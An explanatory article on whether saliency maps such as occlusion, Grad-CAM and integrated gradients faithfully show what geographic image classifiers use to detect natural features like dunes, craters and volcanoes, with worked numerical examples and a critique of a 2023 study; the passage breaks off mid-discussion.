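# Do saliency maps show what a geographic AI has learned? Tests on natural feature detection

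## Saliency maps, natural features and what a correct explanation would be

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat overlay, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. Saliency maps are common in GeoAI, machine learning applied to geographic data such as satellite images and elevation models. One use is to check models that recognise natural features, which are landforms or water bodies of a named kind, such as craters, meanders, lakes and dunes.

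Suppose a model correctly labels an aerial image "sand dunes", but the saliency map is red (high scores) over the flat ground around the dunes and blue (low scores) over the dunes themselves. The map may be wrong, because the model used the dunes and the mapping method put the scores in the wrong place. Or the map may be right, and the model recognises dune images by the kind of ground that dunes tend to sit on. The first fault calls for a different mapping method and the second for different training data, but the map alone doesn't show which fault is present. Finding out requires further tests on the image, the model or the data.

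### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label from a fixed list. The usual kind is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a new grid whose values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to these grids, which lets them respond to larger arrangements, such as a bright crest beside a curved shadow, while the early layers respond to edges and spots.

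The grids shrink along the way, and in one common design a picture 224 pixels on a side ends up as hundreds of 7 by 7 grids at the last convolutional layer, one per pattern. The network then averages each grid to a single number and computes the labels from the averages, so the last convolutional layer is the last point at which it has any record of where things are. A map built from this layer starts as 49 cells, which the software stretches to the size of the image. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) warn in *Opening the Black-Box*, a systematic review of explainable AI in remote sensing, that the stretching can make a map imprecise. Each cell also draws on a much larger area than the square of image it sits over, so a third possible reading of the dune map is that a red cell just beside a dune is red because of the dune.

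The network ends with one raw number per class, the class score. A function called softmax then turns all the scores into shares of one, the class probabilities. For class $c$ with score $s_c$,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over every class on the list. Say there are three classes, with scores of 4 for dunes, 2 for crater and 1 for lake. The probabilities come out at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Now someone paints over a round shadow in the corner of the image, and the crater score drops to 0 while the other two stay put. The dune probability rises to 0.94, although the dune score has not moved at all. A map of the dune probability ought to give that shadow some (negative) importance, and a map of the dune score ought to give it none. Both maps would be correct, about different numbers. (Where an image can carry several labels at once, as in much land-cover work,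 designers usually give each class a separate probability, and these need not add up to one.)

A model can learn to rely on a feature's surroundings during training. The training program compares the network's output with the label a person supplied and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. An image-level label gives a word such as "dunes" for the whole image, without a location, so anything that reliably appears with the word will reduce the error, whether it is the crests or the colour of the gravel between them. With boxes, the person also draws a rectangle around each feature, and the error grows when the model puts its own rectangle in the wrong place. This ties the output to the object, so nearby ground becomes a poor substitute for the feature, though the model can still use it as evidence.

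Drawing bounding boxes takes more labour than labelling whole images, so it is tempting to extract object locations from a model trained without them. Höhl and colleagues describe a detector by Li and co-workers that needs only image labels because it classifies objects directly on top of a saliency map. If the map highlights the wrong place, the detection will be in the wrong place too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

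Faithfulness is how well a saliency map matches what the model actually used. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes a faithful explanation as one that picks out the features that influence the prediction. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person expects the model to use, for example when detecting a dune.

In the dune example, a map can be faithful or plausible without being both. If the model uses the gravel and the map highlights the gravel, the map is faithful but implausible. If the model uses the dunes instead, the same map is neither faithful nor plausible. The worrying case is when the model uses the gravel but the map highlights the dunes. The map looks right, so nobody investigates, and the model fails in a desert where the gravel is a different colour.

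A saliency map can be useful even when it highlights something other than the labelled object. Cheng (2025), in *Explainable AI Applications in GIS*, reproduces a well-known example from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in which a classifier labelled a photograph "horse" and the map highlighted a source tag in red. The tag was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing the label names. Anyone who judged maps by how closely they matched the horse's shape would have rejected the one that exposed this fault.

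Cheng describes a 2023 study in which Hsu and Li trained a classifier on an object-detection dataset of eight kinds of terrain feature. The dataset included bounding boxes, so they could compare each saliency map with the known position of the feature. Cheng calls the boxes the "true value" of the explanation, but also writes that the basis of a model's decision has no true value. The second statement is safer. A box marks where the feature is, so it is a good test of whether a map is plausible. It tests whether the map is faithful to the model only if the model used the feature and nothing else, which is in doubt.

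Klotz and colleagues hold that an explanation has no absolute ground truth, and so no direct notion of error, because the usual definition of "explanation" depends on what humans can understand. That seems right about explanations in general but a little too pessimistic about saliency maps. A map of the dune decision can be held to a narrower standard that people can test: changing its red regions should move the dune score more than changing its blue ones.

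"Changing" has to mean something definite, because the score may respond differently to painting a dune black, blurring it or replacing it with gravel. Redundancy also matters, since removing one of ten dunes from an image may hardly change the score, even if the model uses only dunes. So a map can only be correct relative to a stated output (score or probability, for a stated class) and a stated kind of change. Many disputes over whether a map is "right" are probably about which output or kind of change to use.

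### One decision and the whole model

Höhl and colleagues call an explanation local when it covers the model's behaviour on a single sample, and global when it covers behaviour over the whole dataset. A saliency map is local because it explains the model's output for one image. If a faithful map of one dune image is red on the gravel, the model used gravel for that image. But it may use crests in most other images and fall back on gravel when the light is flat.

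Höhl and colleagues caution that simply averaging many saliency maps can give erroneous results with some methods. Cheng describes a study of Beijing taxi trips in which every sample covered the same city, so each grid cell always represented the same neighbourhood and it made sense to summarise across samples. Dune images are not aligned in this way. The upper-left pixel may show a crest in one image and bare ground in the next, so the average of a thousand maps tends towards a blur. Researchers have to sort the pixels by what they show before combining their saliency values.

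Some researchers use saliency maps to draw conclusions about the landscape as well as the model. Höhl and colleagues summarise a study by Stomberg and co-workers in which a network learned to predict wilderness. Stomberg's team read its maps as evidence that wilderness consists of large areas of natural, undisturbed soil, in contrast to the distinctive edges of human land use. This inference requires that the maps are faithful, that the pattern holds beyond the images shown, and that the model has learned something true of wilderness and not just of the training set. The conclusion is sensible, but it is roughly what a person would have guessed beforehand, so it is weak evidence that the maps were faithful.

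### How satellite scenes differ from photographs

Most methods for drawing saliency maps come from work on everyday photographs, which normally have a subject and a background, such as a dog on a lawn. Klotz and colleagues point out that a satellite scene has no background in this sense, because every part of it, including any lawn, belongs to some class of land cover.

Classes also tend to fill the frame. When the label is "forest" and the whole image is forest, a mask of the forest contains every pixel. Klotz and colleagues show that any map, even a random one, then gets a perfect localisation score, because the score measures the overlap between the map's highest values and the mask. The texture repeats, too. A photograph often has a unique part that identifies the subject, such as a silhouette, and covering it changes the output. Farmland has furrows everywhere, so covering some of them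 leaves many others visible.

Natural features fall between the two kinds of image. A volcano or an isolated crater is compact and has an outline, rather like the dog, while a dune field is more like farmland. Klotz and colleagues worked with land-cover images, so warnings drawn from those images should apply more to dune fields than to volcanoes or isolated craters.

Satellite sensors record near-infrared and thermal radiation as well as visible light, and some use radar. A full attribution scores every pixel in every band, but researchers often combine these scores into a single map. If that map highlights a dune, readers can't tell whether the model learned to use the dune's shape in visible light or its warmth in the thermal band.

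Features also occur together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of ships, which typically appear with sea, so a faithful map of "ship" may well be red on the water. Location can have a similar effect. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), a paper on explanation methods for geographic models, notes that nearby places resemble one another, so the apparent importance of an input can partly reflect where the observation comes from. If all the dune images in a training set come from one desert, the tint of that desert's gravel predicts the label about as well as the dunes do.

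Last, people's expectations are a poorer guide here than they are for a side view of something familiar, such as a dog. Höhl and colleagues remark that scientists often do not fully understand the Earth systems they observe from above, and see them only indirectly and in part. An expert who finds a saliency map implausible may be looking at a bad map, a bad model, or a regularity that nobody had noticed.

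### How often anyone tests the maps

In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) coded 137 studies that applied such models to climate hazards, mostly floods and wildfires, and found that only 27 (19.7%) used an explainability method. The count includes rankings of variables as well as saliency maps, and it covers any use of a method, whether or not the study tested it. They add that a map's looking plausible does not show that it is faithful to the model, and they point to sanity checks, which test whether the map changes when the model is randomised.

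Höhl and colleagues provide the best count of how often explanations are tested. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2017 and October 2023, kept 147 after reading them, and added 60 from their own libraries. All 207 papers use some form of explainable AI on remote-sensing data, and 15 of them (about 7%) evaluate the explanations with quantitative metrics. Klotz and colleagues, citing the same review, give 16 out of approximately 200 (about 8%). Over 90% of the studies rely on anecdotal evidence alone, often a figure with a few arbitrary or hand-picked examples.

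That share includes many papers that explain models of tabular data, where the output is a ranking of things like slope and rainfall, so it is not quite the share of saliency maps that go untested. Of the 207 papers, 72 used methods that trace a network's output back towards its input, as most saliency maps of neural networks do. Even if all 15 quantitative studies were among those 72, roughly four in five (57 papers) would still lack any measurement. Not all 15 were among them; one, for instance, tests attention weights over the dates of crop images. The search ended in October 2023, and practice may have improved since.

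Inspection by eye is also subject to confirmation bias, as Höhl and colleagues note. People favour explanations that fit what they expected and ignore those that do not. An author with twenty maps and room for four in the figure will tend to print the ones with red on the crater. Those four can be genuine and still give a reader very little idea of how the other sixteen look.

Untested saliency maps can still be useful. Höhl and colleagues describe how Beker and co-workers trained a network on simulated images to detect volcanic deformation, the swelling and sinking of ground around a volcano. Maps of the network's output on real data highlighted patterns that were missing from the simulation and that the network mistook for deformation. The team fine-tuned the network on a mixture of simulated and real images that included these patterns, and its performance improved. This is some evidence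 that the maps had revealed a real fault, but it is not strong, because adding real data might have helped a network trained only on simulations regardless of what the maps showed.

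## How occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients produce a map

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, used occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to draw their saliency maps. Occlusion hides part of the image, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients use gradients, which are the rates at which an output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. The software that trains a network already computes gradients to adjust the filters.

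In Hsu and Li's formulas, occlusion and integrated gradients explain the class probability, while Grad-CAM explains the class score. The three methods' maps of the same image are therefore likely to disagree somewhat, even if every map is correct.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the occlusion method in 2014 with a grey patch. Hsu and Li use a black one. The software runs the model on the whole image and notes the probability of the class in question. Then it centres the patch on one pixel, runs the model on the altered image, notes the new probability and moves the patch along by one pixel. If $P_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ for image $x$, and $x^{(ij)}$ is the same image with the patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the value of the map at that pixel is

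$$M_{ij} = P_c(x) - P_c(x^{(ij)})$$

For an image 224 pixels on a side this takes 50,176 extra runs, so occlusion is slow. A value is positive if hiding the patch lowered the probability and negative if hiding it raised the probability. Painting over the round shadow in the earlier three-class example raised the dune probability from 0.844 to 0.936, so an occlusion map would give the shadow a value of −0.092.

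The formula runs into trouble when an image holds more evidence than the model needs. Take a classifier with eight classes and an image with two volcanoes. Volcano A adds 8 to the volcano score, volcano B adds 3, and the other seven classes score 0. With both in view the volcano score is 11 and the probability is

$$\frac{e^{11}}{e^{11}+7} \approx 0.9999$$

If the patch hides A, the class score drops from 11 to 3 and the probability drops by 0.258, to about 0.742. If it hides B, the score drops from 11 to 8, but the probability drops by only 0.002, to 0.998. A map of the drops in probability therefore shows A as more than a hundred times as important as B, and a reader sees only one volcano. A map of the drops in class score, which are 8 for A and 3 for B, would show both.

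This is saturation, where the probability is already so close to 1 that extra evidence barely changes it. Hsu and Li also use saturation to explain why occlusion marked only one volcano in an image with several. That explanation works only if one volcano is clearly stronger than the others. Suppose A and B each add 8. Hiding either one leaves the other, so the probability falls by about 0.002 both times. Display software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value on the map to the highest, so both volcanoes would appear red, as would anything else whose removal lowered the probability by 0.002.

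Hiding both volcanoes in the first example lowers the score to 0 and the probability to one in eight, a fall of 0.875. Hiding each one separately produces falls that add up to only 0.26, so most of the effect occurs only when both are hidden. The map doesn't show this effect unless the patch is large enough to cover both volcanoes at once. With a patch that large, the method assigns the whole 0.875 to the pixel at the centre of the patch, which may be bare ground halfway between the volcanoes. A very small patch hardly changes the output because it leaves most of each volcano visible.

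Switching from probabilities to scores fixes saturation only if the softmax causes it. A network can also saturate before the softmax. If its last layers respond only to the strongest volcano in the image, hiding the weaker volcano, B, changes neither the score nor the probability. The map would then correctly show that B made no difference to this output, even though B alone would have been enough for the label. The patch can also add evidence, since a black square on pale sand has four sharp edges and the network may respond to it as it would to a small lake.

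### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs one run of the model and one partial pass backwards to get the gradients. It starts from the grids at the last convolutional layer, one per pattern. Call the value in cell $(i,j)$ of the $k$th grid $A^k_{ij}$, the number of cells in a grid $Z$, and the class score $S_c$. The software finds how fast the score changes with each cell of a grid and averages these gradients into a single weight for that grid:

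$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the result to the size of the image. A grid whose pattern raises the volcano score gets a positive weight, and every place where the pattern occurs shows up on the map, so Grad-CAM can mark several volcanoes where occlusion marks one.

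*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the standard formula, which includes ReLU. Hsu and Li's equation leaves ReLU out. It also sums the gradients instead of averaging them, but this makes no difference once the software rescales the colours. With ReLU, cells that count against the class and cells that don't matter are both the deepest blue. Without it, the deepest blue marks the strongest evidence against the class, and cells that don't matter may be green or yellow. The equation alone doesn't show which version their software ran, so it is safer not to interpret the blue parts of their Grad-CAM maps.

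The map is also only as fine as the last layer's grids. With 7 by 7 cells on a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide, and an oval crater 40 pixels long and 24 wide has a smaller area than one cell. Enlarging the grid can't recover the oval, which is why, according to Hsu and Li, an oval crater came out round in one of their maps. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that ordinary Grad-CAM-style maps from these layers are noisy and distinguish the classes less well. They use the map from a deep layer to clean up the map from a shallow one.

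### Why Grad-CAM can highlight places the model did not use

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only on networks that end in global average pooling (the averaging of each grid to a single number) and one output layer. The output layer multiplies each average by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results. Leaving aside a constant, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

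The bracket on the right is the CAM value of one cell. The brackets add up to $Z$ times the score, so each bracket divided by $Z$ is that cell's exact contribution to the score. In this design, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every cell of a grid, so averaging the gradients loses no information and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM.

This holds only when the pooled averages feed the output layer directly. VGG16, the network that Hsu and Li trained, normally has three dense layers after its last grids. The first dense layer has separate weights for each cell of each grid, so the network can respond to a pattern in the middle of the image and ignore it at the edge. The gradients then differ from cell to cell, and averaging them discards those differences. Hsu and Li derive their Grad-CAM formula from the pooled design but apply it to VGG16, where the derivation no longer holds.

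A two-cell grid shows the resulting error. One cell, over a dune, has the value 1, and the other, over gravel, has the value 4. The output layer gives the dune cell a weight of 6 and the gravel cell a weight of 0, so the score of 6 comes entirely from the dune. The gradients are 6 and 0, with an average of 3. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 3 and gets 3 for the dune and 12 for the gravel, so the map is reddest over the gravel, which had no effect on the score.

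Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their replacement, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the two-cell example, this gives the correct values, 6 and 0. If one dense layer follows the last grids, HiResCAM provably always recovers each cell's contribution to the score, because each gradient is then the weight that the layer applies to that cell. For a network with the pooled design, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map.

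The proof does not extend to VGG16, which has several dense layers. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for such networks. HiResCAM still gives zero to a cell that the dense layers ignore completely, because the gradient there is zero. But gradients describe tiny changes, and removing a whole dune is a large change that can switch hidden units on or off, so a cell's value may no longer match its effect on the score. Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network with only one dense layer where trustworthy maps matter. For a study like Hsu and Li's, this would mean training a different classifier, and the maps would then explain that classifier instead of the original.

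Draelos and Carin also compared the two kinds of map on everyday photographs of 20 classes, using two networks that each ended in one dense layer without pooling. They measured how far each map was from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which the proof already guarantees, and Grad-CAM's average distance was above zero for every class in both networks. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 online workers without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused on the object in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. A person choosing a method by eye would therefore often have picked Grad-CAM, the less faithful method in these networks.

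Grad-CAM can highlight part of an image that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They took a network much like VGG16, with grids of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first dense layer. Cells higher up still draw on some of the lower image, so the area that could not affect the output at all was a strip 54 pixels high along the bottom edge, or 24% of the image. The network still learned to classify photographs, with the right label among its top five guesses 87% of the time. The team made test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the strip. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives gave positive scores to much of the strip.

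They also prove a version of the result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer and random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters and its dense layer has no connection to the lower half of the filters' grids, the expected Grad-CAM value in the lower half is above zero wherever the image isn't black. The minimum they prove rises with the brightness of the image there. So the map tends to highlight any place where the filters respond, whether or not the later layers use the response. An ordinary VGG16 isn't built with such a disconnected region, so the work shows that the error can occur in a trained network of this kind, but not how common it is.

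In one dune image, Grad-CAM marked the ground around the dunes, while the other two methods marked the dunes. Hsu and Li attribute this to discontinuous gradients, which jump where a ReLU inside the network switches on or off. Averaging is at least as good an explanation, because it can produce the error even where the gradients are smooth. Running HiResCAM on the same image would help to separate the two explanations, because averaging could not be the cause if HiResCAM also marked the ground.

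### Integrated gradients

The simplest gradient map scores each pixel by the gradient of the output at the finished image, but this fails when the output saturates. In the two-volcano example, the probability changes by about 0.25 per point of volcano score when the score is near 2, but by only about 0.0001 per point when the score is 11. Nearly every gradient at the finished image is therefore close to zero, even though the volcanoes are the reason the probability is high.

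Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a reference image and changing it gradually into the real one, collecting gradients all the way. Hsu and Li use an all-black reference, so the intermediate images are the same scene at every brightness from nothing to full. If $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the image, $x'_i$ its value in the reference, and $F_c$ the output for class $c$, the attribution is

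$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The integral is the average gradient for that pixel along the path, and the bracket in front is how far the pixel travelled. Added over all pixels, the attributions come to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F_c(x) - F_c(x')$$

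This property, called completeness, means that integrated gradients divides up a fixed total, whereas the falls in probability on an occlusion map need not add up to any particular total. Suppose the contributions of volcanoes A and B grow in proportion to brightness, reaching 8 and 3 in the original image. The probability rises from 0.125 for the black image to 0.9999, and integrated gradients splits the rise of 0.875 in the ratio 8 to 3, giving A 0.636 and B 0.239. Both volcanoes show clearly on the resulting map, although occlusion could not divide the same probability between them.

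Software can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

According to Hsu and Li, the method's inventors suggest between 20 and 300 steps for an accuracy of 95%. This agrees with the volcano example, where 20 steps give a total of 0.84 and the true figure is 0.875. Five steps give only 0.72, because most of the rise in probability happens while the image is still dark, and they mostly miss it. The same check works on a real image by adding up the map and comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs. A mismatch means too few steps, but a match doesn't show that the values are in the right places, since errors at different pixels can cancel.

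Hsu and Li assume that the output for the black image is near zero, so that the attributions add up to the whole prediction. This can't be true of every class, because the eight probabilities for a black image must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.125 or more. If the network gives a black image a 0.9 probability of being a lake and a real lake image a probability of 0.95, the attributions for the real image add up to only 0.05, and the map will mostly show small effects that nearly cancel.

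Lakes cause a worse problem because a lake pixel in a satellite image can be completely black. With a black reference, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero, and so is the attribution, whatever the gradient. Suppose a network recognises lakes by contrast, with a score of 10 times the brightness of the shore minus 10 times the brightness of the water. If the shore has a brightness of 0.8 and the water 0, the score is 8. With a black reference, the shore pixel gets an attribution of 8 and the water pixel gets 0. Brightening the water to match the shore would reduce the score to 0, but a reader of the map would conclude that the network ignores the water and uses only the land around it.

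A white reference produces a different map for the same image. The water pixel now changes from 1 to 0 and its gradient is −10, so its attribution is 10. The shore pixel gets −2 because it is a little darker than white. The total is again 8, since an all-white image also scores 0. Both maps satisfy completeness exactly but differ on which pixel matters. The black-reference map shows which pixels account for the difference between this image and a black one, so it gives no attribution to the water pixel, which is black in both.

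Switching to a white reference moves the problem to white pixels, which then get zero attribution. That would be a poor choice for an iceberg tongue or a snow-covered volcano. A mid-grey reference does the same to mid-grey pixels. Averaging the maps from several references should reduce the problem, but it makes the comparison less specific. It also helps to check what "black" means in the software. Hsu and Li describe their reference as a black image of all zeros, but many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before passing an image to the network. After that subtraction, an input of all zeros represents a uniform image of the average colour.

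The bracket has a milder effect on pixels that are not black. With a black reference, it equals the pixel's brightness, so among pixels with the same average gradient, the brighter ones score higher, and the map picks up some of the image's own light and dark pattern. The map then looks detailed and closely fitted to the scene, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the network has learned the shape of the feature.

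### Limits proved for whole families of methods

A better formula might avoid the faults described so far, but some limits apply to every method with certain properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing when a person uses it to infer how a model behaves. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two simpler models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.

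A model with one pixel shows how this can happen. The reference is black and scores 0, and the pixel in the image has a brightness of 0.6 and scores 5. Completeness fixes the attribution at 5, because only one pixel can receive the difference. In one model, the score climbs steadily from 0 to 5 and would keep climbing if the pixel were brighter. In another, the score peaks at 7 at a brightness of 0.5 and is falling when it reaches 5. Brightening the pixel would raise the score only in the first model, but the attribution is 5 in both, so their maps are identical. Linearity helps extend the argument to images with many pixels.

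The theorems assume a "moderately rich" class of models, roughly one that includes models whose outputs can bend in this way between the reference and the image. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorems show only that integrated gradients can fail on the worst model in the class. It may still do better than guessing on a particular dune classifier, since training may favour models that bend less. But completeness and linearity, which people often cite as reasons to trust a method, can't by themselves support a claim about what would happen if a dune were darker or absent.

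These theorems do not cover occlusion or Grad-CAM. Occlusion is not complete, since the falls in the two-volcano example added up to 0.26 out of 0.875, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU makes it nonlinear. Given the errors above, this is not a reason to prefer either method. Occlusion does have the advantage that each of its values is the measured effect of a specific change, blacking out one square. Bilodeau and colleagues propose a similar alternative, which is to decide first what one wants to know about the model and then run it repeatedly on altered inputs to find out.

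*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) comes closest to a reply. It accepts the conclusion but argues that the problem doesn't require a rich class of models. Its theorems show that attribution to single features fails even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For a satellite image, this might mean one score for a whole dune or lake, which would suit the contrast-based lake detector, where neither water nor shore means anything alone. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear suggestion of what to do next. That seems unfair, since they suggest repeated evaluation, though this takes a lot of computation if there are many questions to answer.

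*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines whether a ranking of a model's cues can stay the same when the model is retrained. Suppose dune crests and gravel always appear together. Two networks trained on the same images could be equally accurate, with one relying mainly on crests and the other mainly on gravel. The proof assumes that such models exist, which statisticians call the Rashomon property. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then change from one to the other, unless it leaves the pair unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been checked with the program Lean. A map can still be faithful to one fixed network, but a faithful map of one dune classifier may be no guide to the next, even if both were trained on the same images.

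The last of these limits concerns the class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If $g(x)$ is any function of the image, adding it to the score of every class changes no probability:

$$\frac{e^{s_c+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

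The labels and accuracy stay the same, but each score's gradient changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. The argument applies to any classifier that ends in softmax and any map that explains a single class score, including Grad-CAM maps and the score-based versions of occlusion and integrated gradients. In a network of the pooled design, adding the same amounts to the output weights of all the classes is enough to produce such a $g$.

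In the volcano example, hiding A lowered the volcano score by 8 points and hiding B lowered it by 3. Subtracting B's contribution from every class score makes the volcano score 8, all of it from A, and the other seven scores −3. Every probability stays the same, both for the full image and with either volcano hidden. But hiding B now leaves the volcano score unchanged and raises the other seven scores from −3 to 0. A map of the volcano score would therefore leave B out, so switching from probabilities to scores does not reliably fix saturation.

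Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which remove pixels should record the change in probability or accuracy, not the change in the score. For occlusion maps, this advice brings back the saturation problem. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoids it because it doesn't flatten out as the probability $p$ approaches 1. It also depends only on $p$, so no choice of $g$ can alter it. Hiding A lowers the log-odds of "volcano" by 8 and hiding B lowers it by 3, in both the original network and the altered one. These results are so neat because the other seven scores are equal and the effects of the two volcanoes add up. A network that saturates before its last layer would still be a problem, but log-odds looks like a better default for occlusion than either the score or the probability.

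If score gradients can be anything, it is odd that they so often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that ordinary training happens to make each class score a rough measure of how typical an image is of that class. They tested this on small photographs of 100 classes by training networks with an extra term that strengthens or weakens this effect. Strengthening it made the gradient maps clearer and more informative, and weakening it made them less so. Strengthening it also cut accuracy from 78% to 72%. If the hypothesis is right, a gradient map for "dunes" partly shows what makes an image look like the dune images in the training set. Gravel could turn red on such a map because dune images usually contain it, even if it doesn't help the network tell dunes from craters.

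## Evidence from inspecting maps: the 2023 study of natural features

Most researchers who publish saliency maps of satellite images print a few examples and leave the reader to judge them. Hsu and Li instead applied occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to 826 images of natural features and counted how often each method's maps met six goals, such as marking the feature or following its outline. The counts are a useful record of how the three kinds of map look. They are less clearly evidence of which maps are faithful, because someone looking at a map can see whether it fits the landform but not what the network used.

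### The images and the network

The images came from a dataset that Hsu and Li had used for object detection in 2020. It has eight classes (crater, river, meander, hill, lake, volcano, iceberg tongue and sand dune) with 100 to 108 images in each. The paper gives the total as 826 "natural features", but this must be the number of images, since 73 images show several features of the same type. Hsu and Li trained the network on class labels alone, without the bounding boxes, using a random 70% of the images and testing on the other 30%.

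The network was a pretrained VGG16, meaning its filters had already been trained on other images, normally everyday photographs. After further training on the landforms, it correctly labelled 99.83% of the training images (all but about one of 578) and 88.05% of the test images (all but about 30 of roughly 250).

VGG16 has well over 100 million adjustable weights, so it can fit a few hundred images almost perfectly without learning much that carries over to new ones. It did learn something general here, because it classified 88% of the test images correctly, and guessing among eight classes would give about 12.5%. But a random split puts the same kinds of surroundings in the training and test sets, so a network that relies on the gravel around the dunes can do well on both. We therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether the network recognises dunes or gravel.

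### Six goals, with an example of each

The table gives the share of maps that met each goal and the number of images to which the goal applied.

| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Mark several prominent parts of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Follow the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
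| Highlight the important region | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stay clear when the image has several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
| Stay clear when object and background have low contrast | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

Integrated gradients ranks first on the first four goals and last on the other two. Hsu and Li also summarize the results in words. They write "sometimes no" for Grad-CAM's ability to follow an object's shape, but it failed on 56% of the images, and by their own definition failure in most cases should be "often no".

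Hsu and Li illustrate each goal with one image. The network labelled all six images correctly, each with a reported probability of 1.00. Hsu and Li leave the analysis of failures to future work.

In the image with several volcanoes, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked more than one volcano, while occlusion marked only one. Hsu and Li attribute this difference to saturation. Of their six explanations, this one has the most support, because the formulas predict this pattern when one volcano is much stronger than the others.

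The 2023 study also uses saturation to explain the meander example. Occlusion marked two bends of the river but gave far more importance to the one near the centre than to the one near the right-hand edge. The other two methods marked several bends. The occlusion map may not be at fault, however. The paper defines a meander first as "a winding curve or bend in a river" and later as a river with a series of curves. On the first definition, one bend is enough. One clear bend may also have been enough for the network to tell a meander from the "river" class, in which case a map that shows mainly one bend could be quite accurate. The goal of marking the whole feature assumes that the network uses every part a person would point out.

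For an oval crater, occlusion and integrated gradients followed the outline, while Grad-CAM produced a circle because its grids are coarse. Hsu and Li say the first two methods captured the shape better because they work at the resolution of the input image. This is only partly true of occlusion. Its map has a value for every pixel, but each value records the effect of hiding a whole patch, so a large patch would also blur the oval. The paper doesn't give the patch size, and a team that chose a larger patch might get a figure well below 76%.

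The dune image comes next. Grad-CAM alone marked the ground around the dunes, and Hsu and Li treat its map as an error.

The fifth image shows an erupting volcano, a long line of gas and a coastline. Occlusion and Grad-CAM marked the mouth of the volcano, but integrated gradients marked several high-contrast areas. According to Hsu and Li, integrated gradients scores each pixel separately and so picks up edges and thin lines. They count the result as unclear. But a line of gas is good evidence of an eruption, and a coastline may be evidence too if many of the volcanoes in the training images are on islands. If the network used all of these features, a faithful map would be scattered and would fail the goal of a clear map, because "clear" in practice means compact.

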